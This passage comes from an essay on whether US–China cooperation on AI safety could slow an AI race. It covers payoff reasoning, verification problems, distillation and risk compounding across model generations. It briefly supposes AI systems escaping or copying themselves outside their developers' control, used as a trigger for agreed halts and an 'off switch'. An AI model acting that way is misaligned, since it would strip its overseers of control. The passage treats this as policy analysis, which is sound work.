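| | Slowing cuts the chance of losing control by 5 points | Slowing cuts it by 20 points |
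| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild rival (*D* = 20) | Slow down (5 against 4) | Slow down (20 against 4) |
| Bitter enemy (*D* = 80) | Race (5 against 16) | Slow down (20 against 16) |

A large enough shared fear can therefore overcome hostility, which contradicts the strictest version of Gray's paradox. His weaker claim holds, because bitter enemies still need a stronger reason to agree than mild rivals do. Better verification would help by reducing *b*. If cooperation adds nothing to the rival's chance of winning, as with a warning about an AI system that has escaped control, even bitter enemies should want it.

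This works only if leaders believe they could lose control, and American officials have given mixed signals. Hegseth put speed above alignment, and Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In the table's terms, they think *D* is very large and *a* is small. The September summit and Xi's talk of human control suggest that leaders do fear losing control, but agreeing to a dialogue is so easy that it is weak evidence of that fear.

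People who do fear losing control disagree about what to do. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states "must not" build powerful AI first, and wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing. Gray could point out that even this plan makes American restraint depend on Chinese intentions.

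### How AI differs from missiles

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for determining whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, but their methods do not yet produce results that all experts would accept.

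Inspectors could count advanced chips and large data centres, but would learn little from this about what a country's systems can do. Rendall and colleagues argue that two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and might even go to war, each expecting to win. This uncertainty also makes it harder to agree on equal limits, or to show later that an agreement worked.

Private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes. Nixon could sign a limit on American launchers because his government owned them all. An American president who promised China that the US would slow down AI would need legal power over several competing companies. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult, so even those that want to slow down together may need government help. But private development gives employees and customers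 an influence over AI that few people had over missile factories.

Limiting AI could also mean giving up civilian benefits. Slower development could delay medical treatments or cleaner energy, whereas the public loses nothing when a missile goes unbuilt if the country is still safe. Opponents of a limit can therefore appeal to people who have no interest in military competition. A government also does not need a safety agreement to make AI respectable, because it can cite civilian uses such as medical care.

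Progress in AI also spreads unusually quickly. Arbel and Tokson describe distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If followers depend on copying the leader, the leader will slow them by slowing down and help them keep pace by speeding up. That would make unilateral restraint more useful than it was with missiles. Restraint would not slow a rival that could make the same discoveries itself. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines have lasted for decades because copying these technologies requires a whole industry.

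Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes faster than governments negotiate, so a carefully worded limit may be out of date before it takes effect. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which make military programmes more transparent without limiting them. Myrdal would have seen these as agreements that require very little. But a country that does not yet know what to limit may reasonably begin by finding out what the other side is doing.

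### When safety cooperation would slow a race

Safety cooperation is most likely to slow a race if it produces ways to verify limits and governments then adopt limits. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the verification tools before anyone had agreed on when to use them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and are the nearest equivalent to the disarmament advocates. They think every course carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe unless it leads to an internationally coordinated halt. They also want governments to first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous development. This would include verification research, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as one of the safer subjects for rivals to share. Supporters and opponents of a halt could therefore work on verification together, although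 perhaps only the supporters would want to use it.

Warnings can also slow development if governments have decided in advance how they will respond. Suppose the United States and China agreed that if any system copied itself outside its developer's control, both would stop training similar systems until they understood why. A report of such an incident could then interrupt the race between the two countries.

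Cooperation that consists only of talks, incident reports and agreed definitions will probably not change the pace of AI development. It may still prevent a misunderstood accident from starting a war, which would meet Schelling and Halperin's first aim. It would be a mistake to call such cooperation a failure just because both countries kept building more capable systems, and equally wrong for governments to present it as a slowdown.

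The race would speed up if shared research made AI more useful, or if confidence in that research led governments and companies to take fewer precautions. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and companies would build ten generations in a decade. The total risk is about 18 percent. If shared safety work cuts the chance to 1 percent per generation but companies respond by building 20 generations, the total is still about 18 percent, so doubling the pace cancels the benefit. With 30 generations, the total rises to about 26 percent. Nobody can measure the risk of a single generation this precisely, but the number of generations is much easier to observe. A government worried about this effect could begin by watching whether that number rose after an agreement.
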